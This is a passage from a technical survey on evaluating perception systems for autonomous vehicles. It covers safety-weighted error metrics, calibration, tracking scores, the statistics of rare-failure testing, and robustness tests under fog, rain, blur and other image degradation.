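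Kaul and colleagues instead express errors in physical units, scoring a miss by the hardest braking the car would have needed while the object went undetected. For a stationary object, the required braking is *v*² / (2(*R* − *vt*)), where *v* is the car's speed, *R* the distance and *t* the reaction time. At 14 m/s and with the paper's reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a car needs to brake at 2.7 m/s² for a pedestrian 40 metres away and at 6.2 m/s² for one 20 metres away. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², a car whose detector misses the pedestrian until 20 metres cannot brake in time to avoid a crash.

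One group of researchers scores a false alarm by the speed the car would lose, calculated as average deceleration multiplied by duration. In one recording, a phantom object persisted for 19 seconds and would have slowed the car by 7.2 m/s (26 km/h). On nuScenes and a second driving dataset, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the researchers' thresholds for a critical error. Their filter for possible collisions ignores lanes. They recommend the method for finding errors that deserve attention, not as a replacement for tests with a moving vehicle.

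Other measures include more factors. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2020) combines an object's speed, orientation, distance and size with the damage a collision could cause. *EPSM* (2025) adds errors in lane detection but, according to its conclusion, cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety. The more factors a single score contains, the harder it is to tell which one changed it, so evaluators should also report misses and false alarms separately.

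### Calibration

A detector is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. For example, 80% of the boxes with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Calibration matters when planning software treats the score as a probability or engineers use it to set a threshold.

To measure calibration, evaluators sort detections into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct boxes. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of detections in each bin. For example, take 100 detections in two bins:

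| Detections | Average confidence | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.90 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. The detector is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but the ECE doesn't show the direction because it uses absolute gaps. The overall ECE can also be low even when the detector is badly overconfident at night.

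Detectors are harder to calibrate than classifiers, which give one answer for each image. A detector returns a varying number of boxes, and whether a box is correct depends on the match rule. If 80% of boxes with a confidence of 0.8 reach an IoU of 0.5, but only 55% reach 0.75, the same scores are calibrated under the first rule and overconfident under the second. The confidence threshold and the removal of duplicate boxes also change which detections are counted.

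Missed objects are a more serious problem, because an object without a box has no confidence score. A detector that misses half of all pedestrians can still have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. The score also normally describes only whether an object is there, and a planner may need a separate estimate of how far the box could be from the object's true position.

### Scoring a tracker

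For trackers, the oldest of the three common measures is multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA):

MOTA = 1 − (misses + false alarms + identity switches) / ground-truth objects

Evaluators count a ground-truth object once in every frame where it appears. An identity switch occurs when the tracker gives an object a new identity. With 100 misses, 50 false alarms and 10 switches for a total count of 1,000 ground-truth objects across all frames, MOTA is 1 − 160/1,000 = 0.84.

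MOTA is 0.84 whether the misses are scattered over many pedestrians or all fall on one pedestrian for 100 consecutive frames. At 20 frames per second, 100 frames last five seconds, during which a car at 14 m/s travels 70 metres. MOTA also counts an identity switch as one error, even if the switch causes the tracker to lose the object's history, as happened in the Tempe crash.

IDF1 puts more weight on keeping the right identity. Evaluators pair each real object with at most one track for the whole video, choosing the pairs that agree in the most frames. The formula is IDF1 = 2*C* / (2*C* + *F* + *M*), where *C* is the number of predicted boxes that match a labelled box under this pairing, *F* is the number of predicted boxes that don't, and *M* is the number of labelled boxes left unmatched.

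Higher order tracking accuracy (HOTA) balances detection against association, the linking of detections to the right object. At a single IoU threshold, it is the square root of detection accuracy times association accuracy. Detection accuracy is the number of correct detections divided by the sum of correct detections, misses and false alarms. For association accuracy, evaluators take each correct detection, divide the number of frames in which its track matches its real object by the number of frames that either of them covers, and average the results. The full HOTA score is the average of the single-threshold scores over many IoU thresholds.

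Three small cases show how the measures differ. Each pedestrian is visible for 100 frames, and the false alarms form tracks of their own:

| Case | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA at one threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, detected in every frame, with a new identity after 50 frames | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Ten pedestrians, each missed in 10 frames; 50 false alarms | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Ten pedestrians, one missed in all 100 frames; 50 false alarms | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

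The lost identity barely changes MOTA in the first case. In the other two, MOTA and IDF1 are the same whether the system briefly misses ten pedestrians or misses a single pedestrian throughout. HOTA is higher for the more dangerous system, because scattered misses leave gaps in ten tracks and lower association accuracy, while a pedestrian who is never detected has no track to lower it. Evaluators should therefore also report the longest run of misses for each object.

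It also helps to report the two parts of HOTA separately. The two accuracies that Yang and colleagues measured combine to a HOTA of about 0.59 on the dance videos and 0.69 on the street videos, even though the tracker's detections were better on the dance videos.

### Whether offline scores predict driving

All these scores are computed offline, from recorded data. A closed-loop test is a more direct check, because the model's outputs steer the vehicle and so affect its next sensor inputs. In the experiment by Schreier and colleagues, computing the offline scores took about four minutes, while testing one detector on the simulated routes took three days. Developers would save a lot of time if the offline scores predicted the driving results.

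*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) tested networks that drive from camera images. The model with the lowest mean squared error drove best in only six of twelve comparisons. The model that scored best on a different error measure drove best in ten.

Two experiments tested object detectors specifically. Schreier and colleagues connected 16 lidar detectors to the same planning software and drove each on 36 routes in the CARLA simulator. Liao and colleagues tested 12 versions of camera-based detectors in a simulated car park, where a pedestrian crossed in front of a car with automatic braking, and ran 100 simulations for each. The table gives the strength of the correlation between offline scores and results in the simulator, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none:

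| Offline score | Driving score, Schreier and colleagues | Collisions, Schreier and colleagues | Collision rate, Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP or mAP | 0.805 | 0.903 | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 | 0.806 |
| AP with more weight on near objects | Lower than AP | 0.955 | Not tested |
| USC averaged with NDS | Not tested | Not tested | 0.925 |

Weighting near objects more heavily made the offline score better at predicting collisions but worse at predicting the driving score, which also rewards completing the route. This suggests that no single offline score predicts both well.

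The evidence for preferring one score over another is weaker than it looks. With only 16 detectors, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.805 runs from about 0.51 to 0.93, and the one for 0.852 from about 0.62 to 0.95. Half of the detectors were earlier training stages of the other half, so the 16 were not independent. In the car-park experiment, ten of the 12 models were fine-tuned versions of one detector. The researchers had trained five of those ten to cover objects more fully, which their own score rewards. Each experiment also used only one method of deciding when to brake or steer.

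Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, later changed the training of a combined detection and planning model so that errors on the near side of objects counted more. The collision rate, averaged over ten training runs, fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, although NDS also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5. Plans can therefore be safer even when the standard score is lower, but the researchers checked the plans against recorded nuScenes traffic, not in a closed loop.

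Most other recent studies concern planners, which choose the vehicle's path, so they are only indirect evidence about detectors. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for eight planners. The offline score from the NAVSIM benchmark ranked them in nearly the same order as a closed-loop simulator, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.83 for the part of the score that measures progress along the route, but only 0.45 for the part that measures collisions. The planner with the best offline collision score came fifth in closed-loop driving.

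The paper attributes that fifth place to penalties for slow driving, but it also states that its test protocol for these planners reports slow driving separately. A simpler reason for the weak correlation may be that all eight collision scores lay between 97.8 and 99.5, leaving little difference to compare.

*iPad* (2025) compared 20 training stages of one driving model and found that stages with better offline collision scores tended to drive worse in closed-loop tests. It suggests that this is because recorded traffic, unlike real traffic, cannot react to the vehicle. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports correlations with driving score of 0.22 and 0.56 for two existing offline measures and 0.69 for its own. A correlation of 0.69 means that the offline score accounts for only about half of the variation in driving results (0.69² = 0.48).

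All of these experiments concern driving, and comparable ones for flight are hard to find. A detector for other aircraft may have half a minute to find a target only a few pixels wide, so the correlations from city streets are weak evidence about it. Developers of such a system would have to measure the correlations themselves, using simulated or real encounters in flight.

They should also choose their measures before they see the results, because among 1,500 combinations of limits they could find one that favours a preferred detector. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, describes a development process in which engineers define the metrics before training and check the model's performance again after transferring it to the aircraft's computer.

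## How much testing shows that failures are rare

A requirement might be that a car confirms a pedestrian's track in time in at least 99% of encounters. Passing 50 encounters without a failure does not show that a system meets this requirement, because a system that fails 2% of the time has a 36% chance of doing the same. The number of encounters a test needs depends on the failure rate engineers want to rule out.

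### The rule of three

If a system fails in a share *p* of encounters and the encounters are independent, the probability of *n* encounters without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

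If a model misses nothing in 300 encounters, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is at most 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it fails no more than once in 10 million hours takes about 30 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles would have to drive day and night for more than three years to log that many hours.

The 95% is the chance that the test would reject a system with a failure rate of 1%, not the probability that the detector meets the requirement. A system with that failure rate would get through 300 encounters without a failure only about 5% of the time. Even a system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would pass only about 22% of the time.

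Each failure raises the bound:

| Failures in the test | 95% upper bound | Bound after 300 encounters | Encounters needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 1.0% | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 1.6% | About 475 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 2.1% | About 630 |

Engineers have to choose a row before the test. If they plan 300 encounters, see one failure and then extend the test to 475, the probability that a system with a 1% failure rate passes rises from 5% to about 7.5%. Sequential tests avoid this problem with stopping rules that engineers fix in advance. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) points out that sequential tests can also reduce the driving needed when failures occur, because a fixed test would have to start again after each failure beyond the permitted number. But at 99% confidence, the minimum distance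 for a common sequential test is shorter than for a zero-failure test only if engineers let it reject more than about 92% of the good systems it is designed to accept.

An example in the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 applies the same formula to driving distance, but with 67% confidence, which lowers the 3 in the rule of three to about 1.1. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard doesn't prescribe a confidence level, so a claimed failure rate means little without a stated confidence level.

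By the same rule, a 1% upper bound on the failure rate in each of the 240 combinations of weather, light, distance and object class described earlier would require a total of 72,000 encounters without a failure. Even if the true failure rate were 1% in every combination, about 12 of the 240 would pass by luck.

### Why frames are not independent trials

A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames in an hour, but these are not 108,000 independent trials. A detector that finds a pedestrian in one frame will very probably find the same pedestrian a thirtieth of a second later, so the second frame adds almost no evidence. If the detector made no errors in that hour, counting every frame as a trial would give a bound of 3/108,000, or about 0.003%, which is too low.

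The effective sample size, *n* / (1 + 2Σρ), corrects for the correlation between frames. Here ρ is the correlation between results a given number of frames apart, and the sum runs over all gaps. If the correlation starts near 1 and halves every 3.5 seconds, the denominator is about 300. The hour of video then counts as 108,000/300 = 360 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.8% instead of 0.003%.

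If a test contains no misses, all its results are the same and their correlation can't be calculated. Engineers can estimate the correlation from a harder test with some misses, or count each encounter as one trial. Even encounters may be related, for example when they all come from one street on one evening. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) treat a vehicle safety monitor's successive decisions as independent but call this an approximation at best. They also found that logs that don't separate misses from false alarms can lead to overoptimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

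Dependence matters even more when engineers multiply miss rates. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. The probability that it misses the pedestrian in ten consecutive frames would be 0.1¹⁰, or one in 10 billion, if the misses were independent, but 10% if they were fully dependent.

Real detectors fall in between. For example, a detector may miss the one pedestrian in ten who wears dark clothes in 90% of frames, and the others in 1.1% of frames. The average miss rate is still 10%, but the probability of ten misses in a row is now about 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ = 3.5%.

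Assuming that two sensors' errors are independent can understate how often both miss the same object. If each sensor misses one object in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss one object in a million. If a tenth of the first sensor's misses happen in fog that also makes the second sensor miss, both miss at least one object in 10,000. Engineers therefore have to measure how the sensors' errors are related, as researchers did in an FAA study of runway detection.

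### RAND's argument about test miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars for the US research organisation RAND. They used the rates for human drivers in the United States in 2013, which were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table shows how far the cars would have to drive, at 95% confidence:

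| Aim of the test | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than that of human drivers, with no such event in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below that of human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

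A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate the cars' safety, in terms of deaths and injuries, before they went on sale.

Fleets have since grown. The US road-safety institute IIHS cites company figures totalling about 39 million driverless miles for Waymo in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. At that rate, 275 million miles would take about seven years. But Waymo drove these miles in public service, so passengers and pedestrians bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. NVIDIA, which sells safety-assessment tools, still argues that no test fleet could demonstrate a rate of one critical event in tens of millions of hours through road tests, according to Motor1's *Comment prouver qu'une voiture autonome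 est sûre ?*.

### Counting more frequent events

Counting something more common than deaths can shorten the test. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes, because seat belts and airbags will work just as well in driverless cars. He estimated that about 1 million miles would be enough. Thomas (2016), replying under the same title, added that the cars must meet the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers.

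Bishop's proposal also assumes that crashes of driverless cars are no more deadly than those of human drivers. In the RAND figures, there is about one death for every 174 reported crashes. Suppose a driverless car halves the crash rate to 95 per 100 million miles, but many of its crashes involve pedestrians it didn't detect, and one in 50 is fatal. It would then cause 1.9 deaths per 100 million miles, more than human drivers do.

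Engineers can also estimate the rate of a rare failure by multiplying the rate of a more frequent precursor by the probability that the precursor leads to the failure. Directly testing a requirement of at most one false emergency braking per million kilometres would take 3 million kilometres without a false braking. Suppose instead that the software wrongly predicts a collision every 1,000 kilometres, and a later check lets only one in 1,000 of these predictions trigger the brakes. A few thousand kilometres would then be enough to estimate roughly how often the false predictions occur.

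Showing that the later check works is harder. For 95% confidence overall, each of the two estimates needs about 97.5% confidence, which raises the 3 in the rule of three to 3.7. The check would have to stop about 3,700 false predictions in a row, and collecting that many would take 3.7 million kilometres of driving, which is more than the direct test requires. The method therefore saves driving only if the false predictions come from another source, such as recordings from an earlier vehicle. Betschinske and colleagues point out that engineers would then have to show that the old recordings produce the same kinds of false predictions as the new vehicle.

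Extreme-value methods use near misses to estimate the rate of crashes. Suppose that in 1,000 hours of driving, the time left before a collision falls below 1.0 seconds 100 times, below 0.8 seconds ten times and below 0.6 seconds once. Each 0.2-second reduction makes the event ten times rarer. If this pattern continues down to zero, the car will crash about once in a million hours. In practice, statisticians fit a special distribution to the most extreme values.

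Studies reviewed by Betschinske and colleagues extrapolated from near misses and obtained crash rates consistent with traffic statistics, using much less driving than a zero-failure test would need. The estimates depended heavily on which measure of danger the researchers chose. The method also assumes that crashes continue the pattern of the near misses, which is doubtful when the car fails to detect an object. A car that doesn't detect a pedestrian may go straight from normal driving to a collision, without the many near misses that a car braking slightly late would produce first.

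### Importance sampling

With importance sampling, engineers test dangerous situations more often than they occur in traffic and then correct the result. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in one of every 10,000 encounters in traffic, but in half of the encounters engineers simulate. Each simulated cut-in then gets a weight of (1/10,000) / (1/2) = 1/5,000. If 20 of 1,000 simulations end in a crash, all of them after a cut-in, the estimated crash rate is 20 × (1/5,000) / 1,000, or four per million encounters.

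*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) applies this method to cut-ins, using driving data from the University of Michigan. It estimates that 1,000 simulated miles contain as many challenging situations as 2 to 20 million miles on the road. The result covers one type of crash and a simple model of an automated vehicle. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a broader version that selects the vehicle most critical to safety at each moment and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more likely, while the rest of the traffic behaves normally.

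The weights make the estimate correct on average, but only for the traffic model and simulator that produced it. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model predicts, the estimate is half what it should be. Errors in the simulator also affect the estimate.

The estimate can also be wrong if failures occur in situations that engineers believed to be safe. In the example, each ordinary encounter has a weight of about 2, so a single crash in one of them would add 2/1,000 to the estimate, 500 times the previous total. If such crashes are rare enough, the simulation will probably contain none, and the estimate will look precise but be far too low. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) used a learned model to direct tests towards likely failures. The estimate converged faster than with ordinary random testing, but for a small drone, the model did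 not cover all the failures.

Subset simulation splits a rare event into steps. If each of six steps towards a crash has a 10% probability given the one before, the crash has a probability of one in a million, and a few hundred simulation runs are enough to estimate the probability of each step. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) already use similar techniques but named the large number of scenario parameters as a key limitation. This especially affects camera-based detectors, because lighting, clothing, background and dirt on the lens can all change the result.

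### Using prior knowledge

Engineers usually know something about a system before its road test, and Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) replied to RAND with a cautious version of this approach in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The assessor states only a few beliefs about the failure rate, and the method uses the least favourable prior that fits them.

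In their example, the assessor is 90% sure before the test that a car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. The car then needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to show with 95% probability that it is at least as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is only 10% sure, the car needs 476 million. A probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% means 19 to 1, so the test only has to improve the odds by a factor of 2.1. Starting from 10%, or 1 to 9, the factor is 171.

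This also shows that the 69 million miles are weak evidence by themselves. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have a 47% chance of completing them without a death. Most of the confidence comes from the prior, so if the prior is wrong, the claim is unsupported. Betschinske and colleagues found no standard way to turn expert knowledge or data from earlier systems into a prior. Until a standard method exists, they recommend a prior that favours no particular failure rate.

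Engineers can also combine evidence from different scenarios. They list the scenarios in the ODD, estimate how often each occurs, simulate the car's response and add up the expected failures. If a car meets a pedestrian on an unlit road once in 100 hours and fails in one of 1,000 such encounters, this scenario adds one failure per 100,000 hours. The total omits failures in any scenario that engineers didn't list. For example, if they had listed only pedestrians at crossings, the estimate would have left out the situation that led to the Tempe crash.

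Betschinske and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they reviewed is broadly accepted or fully developed for this purpose, and that none can completely replace road tests. A subsidiary of the car supplier Continental funded their study. The conclusion does not favour the sponsor, which would benefit from shorter tests.

### Generalisation bounds for trained networks

Learning theory can bound a network's error rate using its training data instead of a separate test set. The simplest bound treats training as a choice among *M* possible models. With 95% confidence, the error rate on new data exceeds the rate on the *n* training examples by at most √((ln *M* + 3) / (2*n*)), whichever model training selects.

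A small detector might have 10 million weights of 32 bits each. This allows 2 to the power of 320 million different models, so ln *M* is about 222 million. With 100,000 independent training images, the margin is √(222,000,000 / 200,000) = 33, or 3,300 percentage points. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the bound provides no information. Reducing the margin to 5 percentage points would take about 44 billion images.

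Researchers have found tighter bounds, for example by using the fact that many trained networks can be compressed to far fewer bits. Some are below 100%, but they are generally still much too high for a safety requirement, and most apply to classifiers, not detectors.

The same formula is more useful with a separate test set. For one finished model and 10,000 independent test images, *M* is 1 and the margin is 1.2 percentage points. If developers try 20 models on the test set and keep the best, *M* is 20 and the margin rises to 1.7 points. This is one reason Cima and colleagues warn that uncontrolled testing of several models can invalidate such guarantees. They also consider it essential that the inputs in service follow the distribution identified during development.

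### Conformal prediction for boxes

Conformal prediction gives a more practical guarantee for a narrower claim. It adjusts a detector's boxes so that a chosen share of objects, such as 90%, lie completely inside them. A common version works as follows:

1. Run the trained detector on labelled calibration images that developers did not use for training, and match its boxes to the labelled objects.
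2. For each of the *n* matched objects, measure how far it extends beyond each side of its box. The value is negative if the box already leaves room on that side.
3. Sort the values for each side and select the one at position (*n* + 1) × (1 − α/4), rounded up, where α is the share of objects that may extend outside their boxes.
4. In service, move each side of every new box outwards by the value selected for that side, or inwards if the value is negative.

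With 999 calibration objects and α = 10%, the position is 1,000 × 0.975 = 975. If the 975th value for the left side is 6 pixels, the left side of every box moves out by 6 pixels. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains that α is divided by four because an object can extend beyond any of the four sides, and that this is enough to protect the whole box. *TriCCOT* (2026) applies this kind of correction to a detector for objects in space, so that the next stage receives an image of the whole object.

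The guarantee holds for any network and any distribution of errors, provided that the calibration objects and the new ones are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have appeared is equally likely. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. Suppose a detector's errors on one side follow a bell curve centred on zero, and engineers choose a margin that covers 90% of them by day. If the errors are spread twice as widely at night, the same margin covers only 74%. Consecutive video frames aren't exchangeable with frames from a new drive either.

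Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies to the average over all objects. If 90% of the objects are cars and 10% are pedestrians, a coverage of 95% for cars and only 45% for pedestrians still gives 90% overall. Engineers can calibrate each class separately if they have enough examples of each. With the procedure above, a 99% guarantee needs at least 399 calibration objects, and a guarantee that fails only once in a million needs about 4 million.

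Enlarging the predicted boxes doesn't help when the detector misses an object, because that object has no box. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) shows such failures and adds a guarantee that, with a chosen probability, an image has at least as many predicted boxes as real objects. But this guarantee doesn't depend on where the boxes are. If an image contains two pedestrians and the detector finds one of them and a road sign, the count is correct even though the detector missed a pedestrian.

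### Evidence after a model update

These results apply only to the version that engineers tested. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so a new version may have a better average score but miss pedestrians that the old one detected. If developers retrain the detector after a failure during a test of 300 encounters, the count starts again at zero.

Test results from an old version can count towards a new one if there is good reason to believe that the new version is no worse. Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculated how many more miles a new version would need after the old one had completed 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs none. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the original 69 million because the assessor no longer has a strong prior about the new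 version itself, only a belief about how it compares with the old one.

Similar reasoning applies when the model stays the same but the conditions change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) gave the example of a car that had driven in winter and would now drive in summer. With 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones. They left software updates to future work.

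When a detector is replaced with a new version, the recordings from an old test are often more useful than its results. If the camera and its position haven't changed, engineers can run the new version on every recorded encounter and count its misses. The encounters only count as a new test if developers did not use them to train or select the new version. This condition is easy to violate, because developers often most want to train on the recordings in which the old version failed.

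## Testing under weather, darkness and image degradation

Even a large set of recorded encounters may contain few pedestrians seen in fog or through a dirty lens. Engineers can collect real images in such conditions or add a corruption, an artificial degradation of a set strength, to images they already have. In both cases, they compare the detector's performance on clear and degraded images.

### From a clear image to a robustness curve

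A test with synthetic corruptions usually has five steps:

1. List the changes that the camera can meet within its ODD, such as rain and low sun, and add likely faults, such as a dirty lens.
2. Choose several strengths for each change, in physical units where possible.
3. Apply the changes to labelled images, and check that people can still recognise the objects.
4. Run the detector with the same settings on the original and the altered images.
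5. Plot performance against strength.

A suitable measure of fog is the attenuation coefficient β, which describes how quickly contrast falls with distance. An object at distance *d* keeps a share e^(−β*d*) of its contrast. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) tested detectors on street scenes with synthetic fog of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre. At these settings, a pedestrian 40 metres away keeps 82%, 67% and 45% of their contrast. If visibility means the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left, the settings correspond to visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 metres. Weather stations can measure visibility, so engineers can turn such a result into a limit for the ODD, which they couldn't do with a setting like "50% fog" in image-editing software.

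When a car turns, the length of the motion blur in pixels is roughly the camera's focal length in pixels times the rate of turn in radians per second times the exposure time in seconds. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a turn of 0.35 radians (20 degrees) per second, a distant object smears over 7 pixels at an exposure of 1/100 second. At 1/50 second, which might be necessary at night, it smears over 14 pixels, nearly the width of a child 40 metres away (about 15 pixels).

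If a corruption erases an object from the image, no detector can find it, and the test stops measuring robustness. A similarity score for the whole image is a poor check of whether objects are still visible, because a child who fills about 0.04% of a 1920 × 1080 image could vanish without changing the score. People have to check whether they can still recognise each object. Objects they can't recognise still matter for safety, since the car must then slow down or rely on another sensor.

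Suppose a detector finds children 40 metres away in 99.6% of encounters when visibility is 600 metres, 99.2% when it is 300 metres and 96% when it is 150 metres. If the requirement is 99%, the detection rate falls below it somewhere between 300 and 150 metres. Until engineers have tested more visibilities in that range, they should set the minimum visibility for operation at 300 metres.

### Relative drop and retained performance

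Retained performance is the score under the changed condition divided by the score under clear conditions, and the relative drop is 1 minus that value. A detector whose score falls from 0.60 to 0.45 retains 75% of its performance, a relative drop of 25%. These ratios make it easier to compare detectors with different starting scores, but they can obscure safety risks. If the share of pedestrians detected falls from 99% to 98%, the relative drop is about 1%, but the share missed doubles from 1% to 2%.

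The 2019 benchmark by Michaelis and colleagues made it common to compare detectors' scores on clean and corrupted images. It applies 15 corruptions (types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage) at five strengths each, and averages the score over all 75 combinations. Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, retained 60% of its clean score on the everyday photographs of PASCAL VOC and 33% on the street scenes of Cityscapes. Michaelis and colleagues note that Cityscapes contains many small objects. The scoring may also explain part of the gap, because the PASCAL score required an IoU of only 0.5, while the Cityscapes score also averaged over stricter thresholds.

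The benchmark's average gives pixelated images the same weight as snowy ones, so it doesn't predict performance in a particular operational design domain (ODD). Under the benchmark's rules, developers should keep the 15 corruptions out of training, because a detector trained on synthetic snow may do well on the same synthetic snow and still fail in other conditions.

### Choosing the changes in two industrial cases

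Wozniak, Segura and Mazo (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of AI-Based 2D Object Detection Systems*, developed their procedure on two systems from industry. One was a road-monitoring system from the French company Lacroix that detects vehicles and pedestrians in images from cameras at junctions. Lacroix expected cities to install different cameras, so the researchers represented differences in equipment as changes in the image, such as motion blur for a slow shutter and coloured fringes around objects for a poor lens.

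One ranking of image changes multiplied exposure, likelihood and severity, each scored from 1 to 5. A slow shutter scored 1 for exposure because technicians rarely change a camera, 2 for likelihood because they normally calibrate it, and 5 for severity because a failure could contribute to accidents until somebody noticed. Its total of 10 would rank below a more common but less severe problem scoring 3 × 3 × 2 = 18. Engineers who use this score to decide what to test should therefore look separately at every change with a severity of 5.

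The lens example also shows why the strength of a degradation needs care. The researchers measured how much the images changed with a similarity index that compares brightness, contrast and structure. Raising the fringe setting from 0 to 0.25 changed the images by 0.223, while raising it from 0.25 to 1 added only 0.080. A plot of model performance against the setting would look flat above 0.25 because the images barely changed there.

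The second system, which the testing company Kereval built for demonstration rather than hospital use, finds lesions in CT scans. The researchers applied eight kinds of change to the images in the proportions they expected in practice, such as blur from patient movement in 10% of images. Average precision fell from 0.34 to 0.246, a drop of 28%. A domain expert judged that images become significantly harder for people at a distance of about 0.25 on a related similarity measure. The altered images had an average distance of only 0.154, so the researchers allowed a change in score of just 0.01. The detector failed the test because its score changed by more than that.

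Their rule is much too lenient above 0.25, where it permits a change in score as large as the distance. At a distance of 0.26, this detector would still have passed if its score had fallen from 0.34 to 0.08. The hazard analysis should set the permitted loss, since a similarity index doesn't measure harm.

Wozniak, Segura and Mazo then discussed the method with five testers at Kereval. The testers most often named the problem of deciding how much loss is acceptable. They also considered some changes too complex to automate, such as turning a daytime image into a night image. The researchers concluded that testers need domain experts to choose relevant changes, and that collecting real data, the alternative for complex conditions, is costly and often unfeasible. An earlier paper, *Robustness Testing of a Machine Learning-based Road Object Detection System* (Wozniak, Segura Rueda and colleagues,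 2022), compared an industrial road detector with reference models and found room for improvement in both the detector and the metrics.

The 2024 method uses weather, darkness and image degradation tests only for conditions outside the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to operate. A car that is permitted to drive in rain needs tests both inside and outside its ODD, with the results reported separately. A failure in permitted rain means the detector doesn't meet its requirement, while a failure with a broken camera means the car needs a way to detect the fault.

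### Raising the strength until detection fails

In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) of Oxford Brookes University measure how strong an effect must be before a detector fails, which a benchmark with five fixed strengths can't show exactly. They took 100 images, 60 of them from dashcams, and added fog, rain, snow, shadow, sun flare, brightness or darkness in steps of 2.5% of the software's maximum. A detector fails at the first step where its best-detected object changes class or the object's bounding box no longer overlaps enough with the original one. The detector's score is its average failure point over all images.

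Faster R-CNN reached 71.9% across the seven conditions, YOLOv11s 43.5%, YOLOv5s 43.0% and Detectron2 39.6%. YOLOv11s withstood 90.5% of the maximum darkness but only 15.1% of the maximum snow.

The method needs no labels because it compares each detector's output on the degraded image with its output on the original. It therefore never counts a failure when the detector misses a pedestrian in the original image. It also doesn't count a failure when the detector loses a pedestrian in the degraded image but a parked truck remains the best-detected object.

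Faster R-CNN's average failure point of 70% fog is a poor safety limit, though Pettersen and Zhu suggest using it as one, because the detector fails on many images well before that point. They measured a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points for Detectron2 in fog. If Faster R-CNN's failure points had the same spread and followed a bell curve, it would already have failed on about a fifth of the images at 50% fog. A limit should be based on the earliest failures and given as a visibility in metres. The researchers list the missing calibration between fog percentage and visibility as a limitation of their work.

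The tests also revealed faults in the synthetic weather. The confidence of all four detectors fell sharply as the snow level increased from 0% to 2.5%, then rose again as the snow became heavier. It also dropped suddenly at rain levels of about 40% and 60%. Four different detectors are unlikely to share such jumps, so the software that generated the weather probably caused them.

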